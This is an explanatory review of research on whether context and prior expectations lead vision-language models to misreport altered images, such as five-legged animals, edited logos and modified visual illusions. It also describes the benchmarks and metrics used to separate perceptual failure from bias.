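# Whether context and expectation change what multimodal AI models report seeing

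## What it means for expectation to change what a model reports seeing

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures, but the answers do not always depend on the picture. Asked how many legs a dog has in a photograph edited to show five, a model will often answer "four", the usual number for a dog. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found this error with 68 kinds of mammal.

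Newer models still make the mistake. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B a picture of a five-legged wolf ten times. The model said the wolf had four legs every time, and in one run it described "a normal walking dog/canine" in its written reasoning before answering. Four commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave the same answer in 18 of 21 runs.

Saying that a model "saw what it expected to see" can describe several different faults. These faults need different remedies and give different grounds for trusting the model's next answer.

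### Three explanations of one wrong answer

The model may never have captured the fifth leg, perhaps because the leg was too thin or the model took in the picture too coarsely. In this case, called perceptual failure, later processing cannot recover the detail. The model can then answer only from its prior, which is what it expects from training before it takes the image into account.

Under perceptual bias, expectation changes the model's representation of the image, so that its representation of a five-legged dog becomes more like that of a four-legged one. The expectation can be a prior or come from context: a caption, a hint, an instruction or a claim by the user.

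Under judgmental bias, the model's representation of the image is intact and includes all five legs. The prior or the context changes only the answer the model derives from it.

The answer "four" comes from expectation in all of these cases, so a wrong answer that matches common knowledge is not enough to show which one occurred. Perceptual failure and perceptual bias also need to be distinguished carefully, because training shapes the part of the model that processes pixels. If this part records a fifth limb well on an unfamiliar object but badly on a dog, the loss depends on what the object is expected to look like, which makes it a bias. If it loses a thin fifth limb on any object, the fault is perceptual failure.

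### How a model turns a picture into an answer

In a typical vision-language model, a neural network called the vision encoder first divides the image into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The encoder usually has no access to the text. A projection step converts the vectors into the format that the language part of the model uses for words, producing image tokens that each represent a patch of the image. The model then joins the image tokens to the tokens of the question and processes the whole sequence together, as *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) describes.

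The number of image tokens limits how much detail a model receives. Qwen3.8-27B received the five-legged wolf as 84 image tokens, 36 of which covered the legs. Another puzzle that Zhang and colleagues used was a grid of black and white squares, each about 22 pixels wide. Each token covered about 30 by 30 pixels, so it had to represent parts of several squares.

The language part is a stack of layers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) compares models with between 28 and 80 of them. The main operation in a layer is attention. For each token, the model computes weights over the tokens available to it, mixes their contents in proportion to those weights, and adds the mixture to the token's own vector. This lets the end of the question "how many legs?" take up information from the image patches that show legs. In most designs a token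 draws only on tokens that come before it, so whether the text can affect the image tokens depends partly on which comes first.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It selects one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process. Each new token thus depends on the image, the question and everything the model has already written:

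p(next token | image, question, tokens written so far)

This procedure doesn't show why a word scores highly. "Four" can score highly because of the image tokens over the dog's legs, or because the model has recognised a dog and associates dogs with four legs. The words the model has already written also affect the scores. When Qwen3.8-27B was shown a car whose Audi logo had five rings instead of four, it first wrote down the brand and its "distinctive four-ring logo", then counted four rings. The expected number was already in its input when it started counting.

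### Where priors come from, and why they usually help

Much of what a model expects to see comes from text. Developers commonly build a vision-language model by attaching a vision encoder to a language model already trained on a very large amount of text. Vo and colleagues point out that such text contains many visual facts, such as that the US flag has 50 stars and that chickens have two legs.

Models also learn expectations from the images they are trained on. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, distinguish priors about language and world knowledge, such as the usual colour of an animal, from visual and spatial priors about common poses and layouts. Photographs rarely show certain arrangements. For example, the entries they selected from existing image collections contained no object facing straight up or down.

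It is hard to say which kind of training taught the model how many legs a dog usually has. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) replaced the animal's name in the question with a generic word, so that "parrot" became "animal", and the answers of 16 models hardly changed. They conclude that the knowledge must originate on the visual side. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that recognising the subject in the picture is enough for a model to retrieve the usual number, which it could still have learnt from text.

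On ordinary pictures this shortcut usually gives correct answers. The same 16 models averaged 91.6% on unaltered images, and their accuracy did not steadily decline as the number of parts to count increased. On altered images it fell from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more, as expected if larger counts are harder and only the altered images required counting. *CounterCount* therefore treats success on ordinary images as weak evidence that a model has used the details of the image. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) argues that models come to rely on language in this way because the language prior often predicts the answer better than the pixels do, and because benchmarks reward using it.

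A model can be right to rely on priors. If a sofa hides half of a dog, "four" is a good answer to how many legs the dog has. Expectation also helps people when the signal is poor. In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn reviews experiments in which listeners could recognise a word through more noise when the sentence around it made it easier to predict.

A model should combine its prior expectation with the evidence in the image. Suppose one dog in 100,000 has five legs, and a blurred photograph favours five legs over four by 100 to one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 1,000 to one that the dog has four legs, so "four" is still the sensible answer. If a sharp photograph instead favours five by ten million to one, the odds become about 100 to one for five. A strong prior is appropriate when the image is poor, but it does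 harm if it still decides the answer when the image is clear.

### What each explanation predicts

To tell the explanations apart, researchers can ask about the same image in a different way, remove the prior, or examine the model's internal vectors. They often examine the vectors with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as the number of legs, from them.

| | Ask differently | Remove the prior | Read the internal vectors |
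|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual failure | No wording recovers the leg, though a finer image may | Errors remain, but no longer gather at "four" | A probe cannot find the fifth leg |
| Perceptual bias | The answer improves if the new wording also changes the representation | The answer and the representation both improve | The vectors for the same image shift towards the expected count |
| Judgmental bias | The answer improves while the representation of the image stays the same | The answer improves while the representation stays the same | A probe finds five legs even when the model answers "four" |

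The wording of a question can strongly affect whether a model relies on the image or on what it already knows. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, recoloured everyday objects and asked five models two questions about each picture. When asked what colour a blue strawberry is "here", the models gave the colour shown in at least 86% of cases. When asked what colour a strawberry "usually" is, they answered correctly in only 18% to 56% of cases, because they tended to keep reporting the colour shown. Here the image displaces knowledge the model has, which is the opposite of the mistake with the five-legged dog.

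Worked examples are another way of asking differently. Wang and colleagues placed pictures with correct answers, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5", ahead of the question, and they describe the expected effect with a formula:

p(answer | image, question, examples) = Σₛ p(answer | image, question, s) × p(s | image, question, examples)

A model can arrive at an answer in different ways, such as recalling the usual number of legs or counting the visible ones. Examples can lead it to rely less on recalling and more on counting, but this will not help if it cannot count the legs in the first place. Across five kinds of task, 16 examples raised the accuracy of the largest model tested by 27.2 percentage points on images that contradicted its prior expectation, and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This suggests the model had often captured the detail but answered from its prior expectation anyway.

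On counting alone, accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered images but fell by 6.3 points on ordinary ones, a drop that Wang and colleagues attribute to weak counting ability. Some of the gain could reflect a greater readiness to report an unusual number rather than a better ability to tell four legs from five. Psychologists call this readiness the criterion and the ability to tell the cases apart sensitivity. Separating the two requires control images, in this case matched pictures of dogs with the normal number of legs.

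Perceptual failure is easiest to recognise when there is no prior expectation about the answer. In *BaseRSI*, Qwen3.8-27B counted the black squares in a grid that had 58, a number nobody would expect, and its answers ranged from 52 to 64. Zhang and colleagues then altered the model to process the picture as if it were larger, using 2,115 image tokens instead of 72, and it answered 58 in all five runs.

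With 2,124 image tokens instead of 84, the model counted five legs on the wolf in all five runs. Building in a procedure to count what is visible and ignore the typical value left the answer at four. The Audi logo showed the opposite pattern. Four times as many image tokens changed nothing, while the counting procedure alone, at the original resolution, produced the right answer in two of three runs. Both wrong answers matched the expected number, but they appear to have had different causes, perceptual failure for the wolf and judgmental bias for the rings. Each result comes from a single picture and a handful of runs. The counting procedure also did not guarantee an accurate count, since one run in seven counted six rings even when it was combined with more image tokens.

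Removing the prior or improving the image should improve the answer whether the bias is perceptual or judgmental, so distinguishing the two requires evidence from inside the model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues reasoned that if models call a blue banana yellow because they failed to capture the blue, the internal trace of blue should be weaker when they answer wrongly. In most of the models they tested, it was about as strong as when the models answered correctly. This counts against perceptual failure, but perceptual bias remains possible, because a vector can carry a readable trace of blue and still have shifted towards yellow. Song and colleagues found that text placed before an image can change the image tokens, so such a shift is possible in at least some designs. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests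 whether the model uses it by copying an internal vector from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes.

### How far the comparison with people goes

The distinction between a changed representation and a changed answer comes from the study of human vision. Pylyshyn uses the term cognitive penetration for cases where a person's beliefs or goals change what the person sees, in a way that makes sense given the content of those beliefs or goals. Looking at a different part of the scene does not count, nor does drawing a different conclusion from the same percept. He argued that beliefs and goals cannot influence an important part of vision in this way, and the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl later defended a similar position.

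This debate is useful for studying models because its participants had to work out which observations would count as a change in seeing. What looks like an effect of belief on perception may come only from where people look or what they conclude, and the same alternatives apply to a model that answers "four". The debate's terms do not transfer exactly to models. Pylyshyn accepts that the visual system has built-in assumptions about the world, but he does not count these as cognitive penetration. A vision encoder that represents every dog as roughly four-legged, whatever the accompanying text, would resemble such an assumption. A caption that altered the image tokens would be much closer to what he meant by cognitive penetration.

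The larger difficulty is that no theory settles which internal stage of a model's processing should count as what the model saw. Human experiments assume that things look a certain way to a person, and that this is distinct from what the person concludes or reports. A model has the encoder's output, the image tokens after each of several dozen layers, and the answer. Anyone claiming that expectation changed what a model saw therefore has to specify the stage.

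Asking a model how a figure looks does not settle whether it sees the figure that way. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) showed two Claude models drawings such as a pair of equal lines that people see as unequal. When asked which line is actually longer, the models gave the illusory answer in at most 13% of cases. When asked which line looks longer, they gave it in 71% to 89% of cases, even directly after reading that the lines were equal. People respond in much the same way, and in people this is a classic sign that knowledge does not change how things look. Watanabe notes that the models may equally have learnt how people describe such figures, and that the data cannot separate the two explanations.

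The word "seen" in a model's report is no more reliable. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) inserted concepts directly into a model's internal vectors and had the model report what it had seen and what it had merely thought. When the disturbance to the vectors was strong, the model often reported seeing some generic object, such as a cat, and invented a matching thought. Researchers can test the three explanations without settling whether any conscious experience accompanies such a report.

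## Tests with images that contradict common knowledge

The five-legged dog is one of a family of tests that work the same way. Researchers pick a fact that almost everyone knows, such as the three stripes on an Adidas shoe, and make a counterfactual image, a picture in which that fact is false. They then ask models neutrally worded questions about the picture and count how many answers match the familiar fact instead of the picture.

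Researchers first check that a model answers correctly about an unaltered control image, because a model that has never learnt the Adidas logo, for example, has no expectation about how it should look. The question also must not suggest the expected answer. Vo and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks often asked questions such as "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" about a picture in which the cat was smaller. An error on such a question may come as much from its wording as from what the model knows about cats.

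### How models answer when one detail changes

Vo and colleagues built VLMBias, a benchmark of 1,392 images in seven domains, with plain questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They used an image generator to draw well-known animals from the side and add one leg to each, and kept 91 animals whose extra leg was clearly visible. They altered car and shoe logos in a similar way. They used code to draw flags with an extra or missing star or stripe, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column. The other two domains are optical illusions and grids of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours.

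The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). All five answered every question about a set of 66 unaltered images correctly. On the benchmark itself, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were wrong answers that matched common knowledge.

| Domain | Mean accuracy of five models |
|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% |
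| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% |
| Logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.87% |

The illusion questions allow only two answers, so random guessing would score about as well as the models did. Excluding them lowers the average to 11.4% across the other six domains.

Comparing a model's answers to the normal and altered versions of a picture shows more directly whether the changed detail affects what it reports. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for 197 pairs from VLMBias with a small model, Qwen-3B. The model was right about 138 of the normal images but only 6 of the altered ones. In 131 of the 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit. With the question changed to "Count the legs of this animal", the model still kept its answer in 120 of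 132 cases.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models correctly answered yes for all of the original images and no for 25.11% of the altered ones. This difference suggests that the models are somewhat sensitive to the alterations but strongly biased towards answering yes, which is a milder failing than Vo and colleagues' conclusion that the models cannot tell the two versions apart.

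*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that models' errors leaned systematically towards the expected answer in tasks beyond counting. Its pairs of original and altered images also tested whether an object was present, the attributes of clothes and everyday objects, and the type of a medical image.

### What happens without the background, or with more reasoning

A background, such as the car around a logo or the board under chess pieces, helps a model recognise the subject of an image. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that were wrong but matched common knowledge fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

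Removing the background reduced the number of answers that matched the familiar fact by about 41 per 100 questions, but increased the number of correct answers by only 21. Other wrong answers rose from about 7 to about 27 per 100. On balance, in about half of the cases where the models stopped giving the usual number, they still did not give the correct one. Some of the original errors may therefore have hidden a real difficulty with seeing or counting.

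Alzahrani and colleagues tried a related manipulation on their benchmark, CounterCount. They kept the parts to be counted sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the subject. Accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 points across 16 models. They point out that blurring cannot fully prevent recognition, because the shape of a leg or a feather can be enough to identify a bird.

On a subset of questions, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' reasoning got longer, then declined. The share of familiar wrong answers kept falling, so the longest reasoning tended to end in some other wrong answer. This is a correlation, and the models may have written most about the pictures they found hardest.

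When o4-mini could run code to crop and enlarge the picture, its accuracy kept improving the longer it worked. This is likely because enlarging part of a picture can give the model new detail, which it can't get by writing more. But the model used these tools on only 29.66% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

### Measuring each model's own expectation

VLMBias fixes the expected answer in advance, which assumes that it is the same for every model. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Seeing is Believing* and found that the priors of six models agreed in fewer than 80% of cases. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B for the colour of a dolphin without showing it a picture, it strongly favoured pink. A photograph of a pink dolphin would be a poor test for this model, because the model could answer correctly without using the image.

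Ma and colleagues' benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 images of things that are rare but real, such as a square watermelon, each with a four-choice question. They avoided impossible scenes because a model might fail on those if it has trouble reasoning about impossible things. Every model answers each question first without the image, to measure its prior, and then with it. The prompt is the same both times and includes an instruction to make a best guess if the model cannot see an image.

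Call the answer without the image a_B, the answer with the image a_V and the correct answer a*. The prior adherence rate (PAR) is the share of questions on which the model keeps its blind answer, among those where the blind answer was wrong:

PAR = (number of questions with a_V = a_B and a_B ≠ a*) / (number of questions with a_B ≠ a*)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions without the images and gets 10 right. Those 10 are excluded. When shown the images for the remaining 90, it repeats its earlier answer 36 times, gives the correct answer 45 times and picks a different wrong option 9 times. Its adherence rate is 36/90, or 40%, and its accuracy on the filtered questions is 50%.

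This rate counts only final answers. The second measure, visual information gain (VIG), tracks how far the image moves the model's confidence in the correct answer. If p_B is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer without the image, and p_V the probability with it, then:

VIG = ln[p_V / (1 − p_V)] − ln[p_B / (1 − p_B)]

In practice, Ma and colleagues add a tiny constant to each numerator and denominator so that the formula still works when a probability is 0 or 1. For a photograph of a black swan, a model might give "black" a probability of 2% without the image and 30% with it. The odds rise from 1:49 to 3:7, a factor of 21, so the gain is ln 21, or about 3.0. If most of the remaining probability is on "white", the model still answers "white", which counts as a failure in the adherence rate even though the image had a considerable effect. If the probability of "black"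 had reached 60%, the gain would have been about 4.3 and the model would have answered "black".

The gain is therefore the logarithm of the factor by which the image multiplies the odds. It corresponds to the strength of the evidence in the earlier calculation about a blurred five-legged dog. A low gain on a clear picture means the model either captured little of the relevant detail or gave it too little weight. Output probabilities alone are not enough to tell which.

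Ma and colleagues tested 24 models. The three commercial ones adhered least to their priors, though one open model was at about the same level. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept its wrong blind answer in 26.01% of cases, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in 28.64% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.44%. Their filtered accuracy was 69.94%, 68.00% and 65.87%, respectively. Nearly nine in ten of their errors therefore repeated the blind answer, compared with the one in three expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Adherence among the 21 open models ranged from 30.04% to 72.11%.

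A blind test, which gives the model the question without the image, works only if the question alone creates an expectation. "What colour is the dolphin?" does, but "How many legs does this animal have?" has no definite usual answer until the model identifies the animal. The test can therefore miss expectations that arise only from the picture.

### Whether larger and newer models do better

Ma and colleagues write that adherence to priors does not improve with scale. Their own figures show it falling considerably as models grow. The table gives model sizes in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

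| Model family | Smallest and largest size | Adherence rate, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 2 and 38 | 51.5% to 30.0% |
| InternVL3 | 2 and 78 | 62.8% to 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 and 72 | 63.2% to 37.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 and 8 | 59.4% to 42.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 and 27 | 55.6% to 39.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 and 72 | 72.1% to 59.5% |

The only increase between neighbouring sizes is in InternVL3, from 36.80% at 38 billion parameters to 36.95% at 78 billion. In the breakdown by type of prior, adherence falls at every step in every family. The figures support the weaker claim that scale reduces the problem without removing it. Ma and colleagues also report that the image strongly changes the probabilities on more questions in larger models, but the share of questions on which it hardly changes them does not shrink.

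Results on other benchmarks differ on whether larger models do better. On CounterCount, Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger open models were more accurate on altered images in every family except Gemma-3. On VLMBias, Vo and colleagues found that larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models did worse than smaller ones, giving the wrong answer that matches common knowledge about 1.26 times as often. Qwen2.5-VL improves with size on ViSiP-Bench but gets worse on VLMBias. One possible reason is that a larger language component strengthens a model's knowledge of how many legs a dog has without helping it see the legs in the image more accurately, but neither benchmark tests this.

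CounterCount, a more recent test of counting, contains 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels, and mostly uses small numbers. The average accuracy of the 16 models tested fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%. On altered images it scored only 47.5%, while two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1%.

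People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones. Alzahrani and colleagues took the majority answer of 25 people per image, after screening out careless participants, so one person working alone would probably score somewhat lower. The gap between people and models is still very large. The models answered without extended reasoning, but turning it on in four of them raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 points. In ViSiP-Bench, prompting one model to reason step by step increased its adherence to the prior.

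Current models also make mistakes on easy pictures where common knowledge suggests no particular answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 text and image questions that people find simple, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

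On Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, the best five of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. When they had to be right on every variant and on repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best result was 92.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

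Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, so the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. But it shows that strong models still misread pictures when no familiar fact could mislead them. Some of the errors on counterfactual images may also be misreadings of this kind.

### Why models name colours correctly but miscount legs

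When Lietzow and colleagues asked what colour a recoloured object was "here", models did far better, naming the colour shown in at least 86% of cases. The two kinds of test used different models and pictures, but the gap between 86% and the 2.12% accuracy that VLMBias recorded for animal legs is too wide to dismiss for that reason.

The wording of the prompt explains little of this result. The word "here" directs a model to the picture, but an equally direct instruction only slightly improved counting. When Alzahrani and colleagues told their models that some images were digitally altered and added "Count only what you actually see," average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

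Counting may simply be hard for these models. They count badly even when world knowledge offers no answer, as with the patterned grids that Vo and colleagues invented for VLMBias. Training also matters. Vo and colleagues report that models trained specifically to count, such as Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36.02% on VLMBias and gave the familiar wrong answer less than half as often.

Models also fail on altered images when there is nothing to count, so difficulty with counting cannot fully explain the errors. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 47.4 points lower on altered images than on ordinary ones for questions about the direction an object faces, and 42.0 points lower for questions about the spatial relation between objects. In an example from Ma and colleagues that requires only reading, a boy in a picture has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote,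 most mainstream models give the correct result of the sum, 114.

The size of the change may also matter. Recolouring a strawberry alters nearly all of the fruit, while an extra leg takes up a small part of a picture. On VLMBias, accuracy was 0.44% for car logos and 17.57% for shoe logos. Vo and colleagues suggest that this is because the logo on a car often takes up less of the image. They also suggest that scores were slightly lower for birds than for mammals because birds have thinner legs.

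But size alone does not explain the errors on CounterCount, where the edits are clear enough for people to answer almost perfectly in a few seconds. It also does not explain the errors about direction, which concern a whole object.

The prior may also be stronger for leg counts than for colours. Almost every dog has four legs, but unripe strawberries are green and cartoon strawberries can be any colour. The CounterCount results by category fit this idea. Models gave the usual number for 73% of altered images of bugs but only 9% of altered images of houses, and houses vary much more than insects in their number of parts. On ViSiP-Bench, GPT-5.5 kept its wrong blind answer on 35.2% of scientific and mathematical questions and on 12.1% of questions about physical properties, the category closest to colour.

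None of these comparisons isolates the strength of the prior, because the objects also differ in other ways. Insect legs, for example, are thinner and more numerous than the chimneys on a house. The patterned grids also show that a picture can create its own expectation. When Vo and colleagues asked about the odd cell, 43.45% of answers matched the number that the surrounding pattern predicted, although no model could have learnt that number as a fact about the world.

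Questions about colour and number also differ in how much of the image the model must combine to answer them. Every patch of a blue strawberry is blue, so one image token could be enough to identify its colour. Each leg of a five-legged dog looks ordinary, so the model has to combine several patches to find that there are five. Direction and spatial relations also depend on how parts are arranged, which would explain why models fail on them too. The neon sign in Humanity's First Exam is consistent with this, because a question about colour becomes difficult once the model must first find the third letter of each word.

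This account is plausible but untested. One test would be to colour one leg blue in an image of a normal dog and ask the model what colour that leg is. The change would be about as small as an extra leg, and the model would have to find the leg but not count anything. If models named the colour reliably, the size of the change could not be the main reason they miss a fifth leg.

### When failing to see produces the expected answer

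On CounterCount, 39.1% of the answers to altered images gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors. Alzahrani and colleagues take this as evidence that models favour prior knowledge over what they see. They argue that if the models were merely bad at counting, the errors would be spread over many numbers.

That argument works against a model that miscounts and reports the result, but not against one that recognises a dog, misses the fifth leg and sensibly answers "four".

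Three models could each score 100% on ordinary images and 50% on altered ones, with every error matching the prior, but for different reasons. The first detects the odd detail in only half of the altered images and gives the usual number for the rest, which is perceptual failure. The second detects the detail every time but still gives the usual number half the time, which is judgmental bias. The third's representation of the image shifts towards the usual number half the time, which is perceptual bias. Neither accuracy nor the prior adherence rate would distinguish them.

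Answers about missing parts are even harder to interpret. Models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the CounterCount images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Alzahrani and colleagues checked that the edited regions were fully visible, but a model may still treat a missing leg as hidden, as with the dog behind the sofa. Hidden parts can't explain a failure to count an added one, so images with added parts give a clearer measure of error.

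Some results suggest that the models' errors are not simply a failure to capture the detail. Vo and colleagues presented every VLMBias image at three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels along the longer side, and found that size had only a marginal effect on accuracy. If coarse processing had hidden the extra parts, larger copies should have improved accuracy, provided the models turned them into more image tokens. However, when Zhang and colleagues tested a single five-legged wolf, more image tokens corrected the count.

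Vo and colleagues also trained a probe to read the number of legs from the output of vision encoders, and it was right 95.26% of the time. The internals of the five commercial models are not public, so the encoders must have come from other models. The probe also tests only the first stage of processing, and information can still be lost or altered between the encoder and the model's answer.

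## Tests with visual illusions

In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, so anyone testing a model with such figures must ask separately whether the lines are equal and whether they look equal.

Famous illusions are a poor test for models because the internet has many copies of them with explanations. A model can recognise the illusion and recall the answers to both questions without comparing any lines. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) asked models to name three classic illusions, including the Müller-Lyer. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named all three correctly every time.

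### Figures that only resemble illusions

If a model is answering from memory, it should give the usual answer even when the picture no longer contains the illusion. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten famous figures to remove the illusion. In one, the Müller-Lyer lines actually differ greatly in length. In another, an ordinary duck replaces the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing. Ullman calls these pictures illusion-illusions because they seem illusory only to an observer who mistakes them for the originals.

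GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, the leading models of the eight Ullman tested, described most of these pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion. They also reported illusions in some of the plain control images. The study used one altered picture per figure, and Ullman alone scored the open-ended replies, so it shows that the error occurs but not how common it is.

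Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, repeated the test with fixed answer options, 52 human participants and separate questions about what each figure actually showed and how it looked. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of genuine illusions. The researchers then altered the figures it had answered correctly so that, for example, the circle that looked bigger really was bigger. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 14% of these. For another 81%, it correctly identified, for example, which circle looked bigger but wrongly answered that the two were actually the same size. The majority answer among the human participants was correct for every altered figure they saw.

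Claude 3.5 got both answers right for none of the altered figures. It scored only 12% on control images, which leave out the parts of the figure that create the illusion, such as the circles around the one to be judged. GPT-4o scored 52% on its controls. GPT-4o may therefore have made many of its errors by recalling a famous illusion, but Claude's errors look more like a general tendency to answer "same".

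Newer models make the same mistake. *IllusionBench+* (2025) found that GPT-4o did well on classic illusions but worse on "trap" images that merely resemble them. This fits the near-chance scores that Vo and colleagues found on their illusion questions. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) report near-perfect accuracy on genuine illusions but accuracy well below chance on altered ones. They suspect that training data contain many real illusions and almost no altered ones.

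Wang and Wang also let Google's Gemini Flash models draw on the picture. To check whether a line was straight, the models drew a straight reference line beside it, usually in the right place. They then often called the original line straight, even though it visibly curved away from the reference. This observation comes from reading transcripts, not from a count of cases. It suggests a bias in judgment, but the models may instead have failed to register the gap between the lines.

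Changing the picture helps much more than asking the model to be careful. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 62.75% to 98.41% on a sample of 63 images. They cut out the shapes to be compared, added reference lines, wrote prompts for each type of illusion and took a majority vote over five answers. On the full set of 630 images, their system scored 98.57% on originals and 82.38% on altered figures. They believe the changes stopped the model from recalling the illusion. But removing the surroundings would also remove a real perceptual illusion, and some of the added lines did part of the comparison for the model.

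### Graded changes and matched controls

A model might also give the usual answer about an altered figure because it can't detect the change. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built the VI-Probe benchmark to distinguish this failure from recall. They altered 27 classic illusions at ten strengths each so that the correct answer reversed, for instance by making two equal circles unequal. They also made matched controls by removing the elements that induce the illusion from both the original and altered images.

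Each image comes with two opposite questions, such as whether the circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes. A model gets credit for an image only if it answers both correctly. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 15 models and a ratio, R, that Sun and colleagues use to compare the two kinds of image.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
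|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

R divides the change in accuracy on the illusions by the change on the controls, ignoring whether each is a rise or a fall:

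R = |original illusion − altered illusion| / |original control − altered control|

For GPT-5, accuracy fell by 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 points on the illusions and by 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 points on the controls, a ratio of 1.97. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Sun and colleagues interpret a ratio well above 1 as memory overriding vision, a ratio near 1 as competition between the two, and a ratio below 1 as weak visual processing.

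The ratio can't support such specific conclusions. If a model always answered "same", its accuracy would fall from about 100% to about 0% on both kinds of image, giving a ratio of about 1 without any competition between vision and memory. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low ratio partly because its accuracy on the original illusions was too low to fall much. GPT-4o mini has a ratio of 1.15 on size illusions, even though its accuracy rose from 20% on the originals to 67% on the altered versions.

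The accuracies are more informative. GPT-5 answered 52.2% of altered controls correctly but only 4.5% of altered illusions, so the inducing elements lowered its accuracy by about 48 percentage points. But it also got almost half of the altered controls wrong, and those contain no illusion. For 25 of the 27 original figures, the correct answer is that things are the same, straight, parallel or aligned. A general tendency to give such answers could explain much of the drop in accuracy on the controls.

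It is also puzzling that GPT-5's accuracy on altered controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alteration became stronger, since larger differences should be easier to detect. Sun and colleagues do not explain this drop, which casts doubt on using the controls to measure ordinary visual difficulty. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength. This fits a recalled answer better than a perceptual illusion, which a large enough real difference should overcome.

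Another result supports the recall explanation more directly. Sun and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the arrowheads and tails of the Müller-Lyer figure, with no lines to compare, and every time it still gave the usual answer that the lines were equal.

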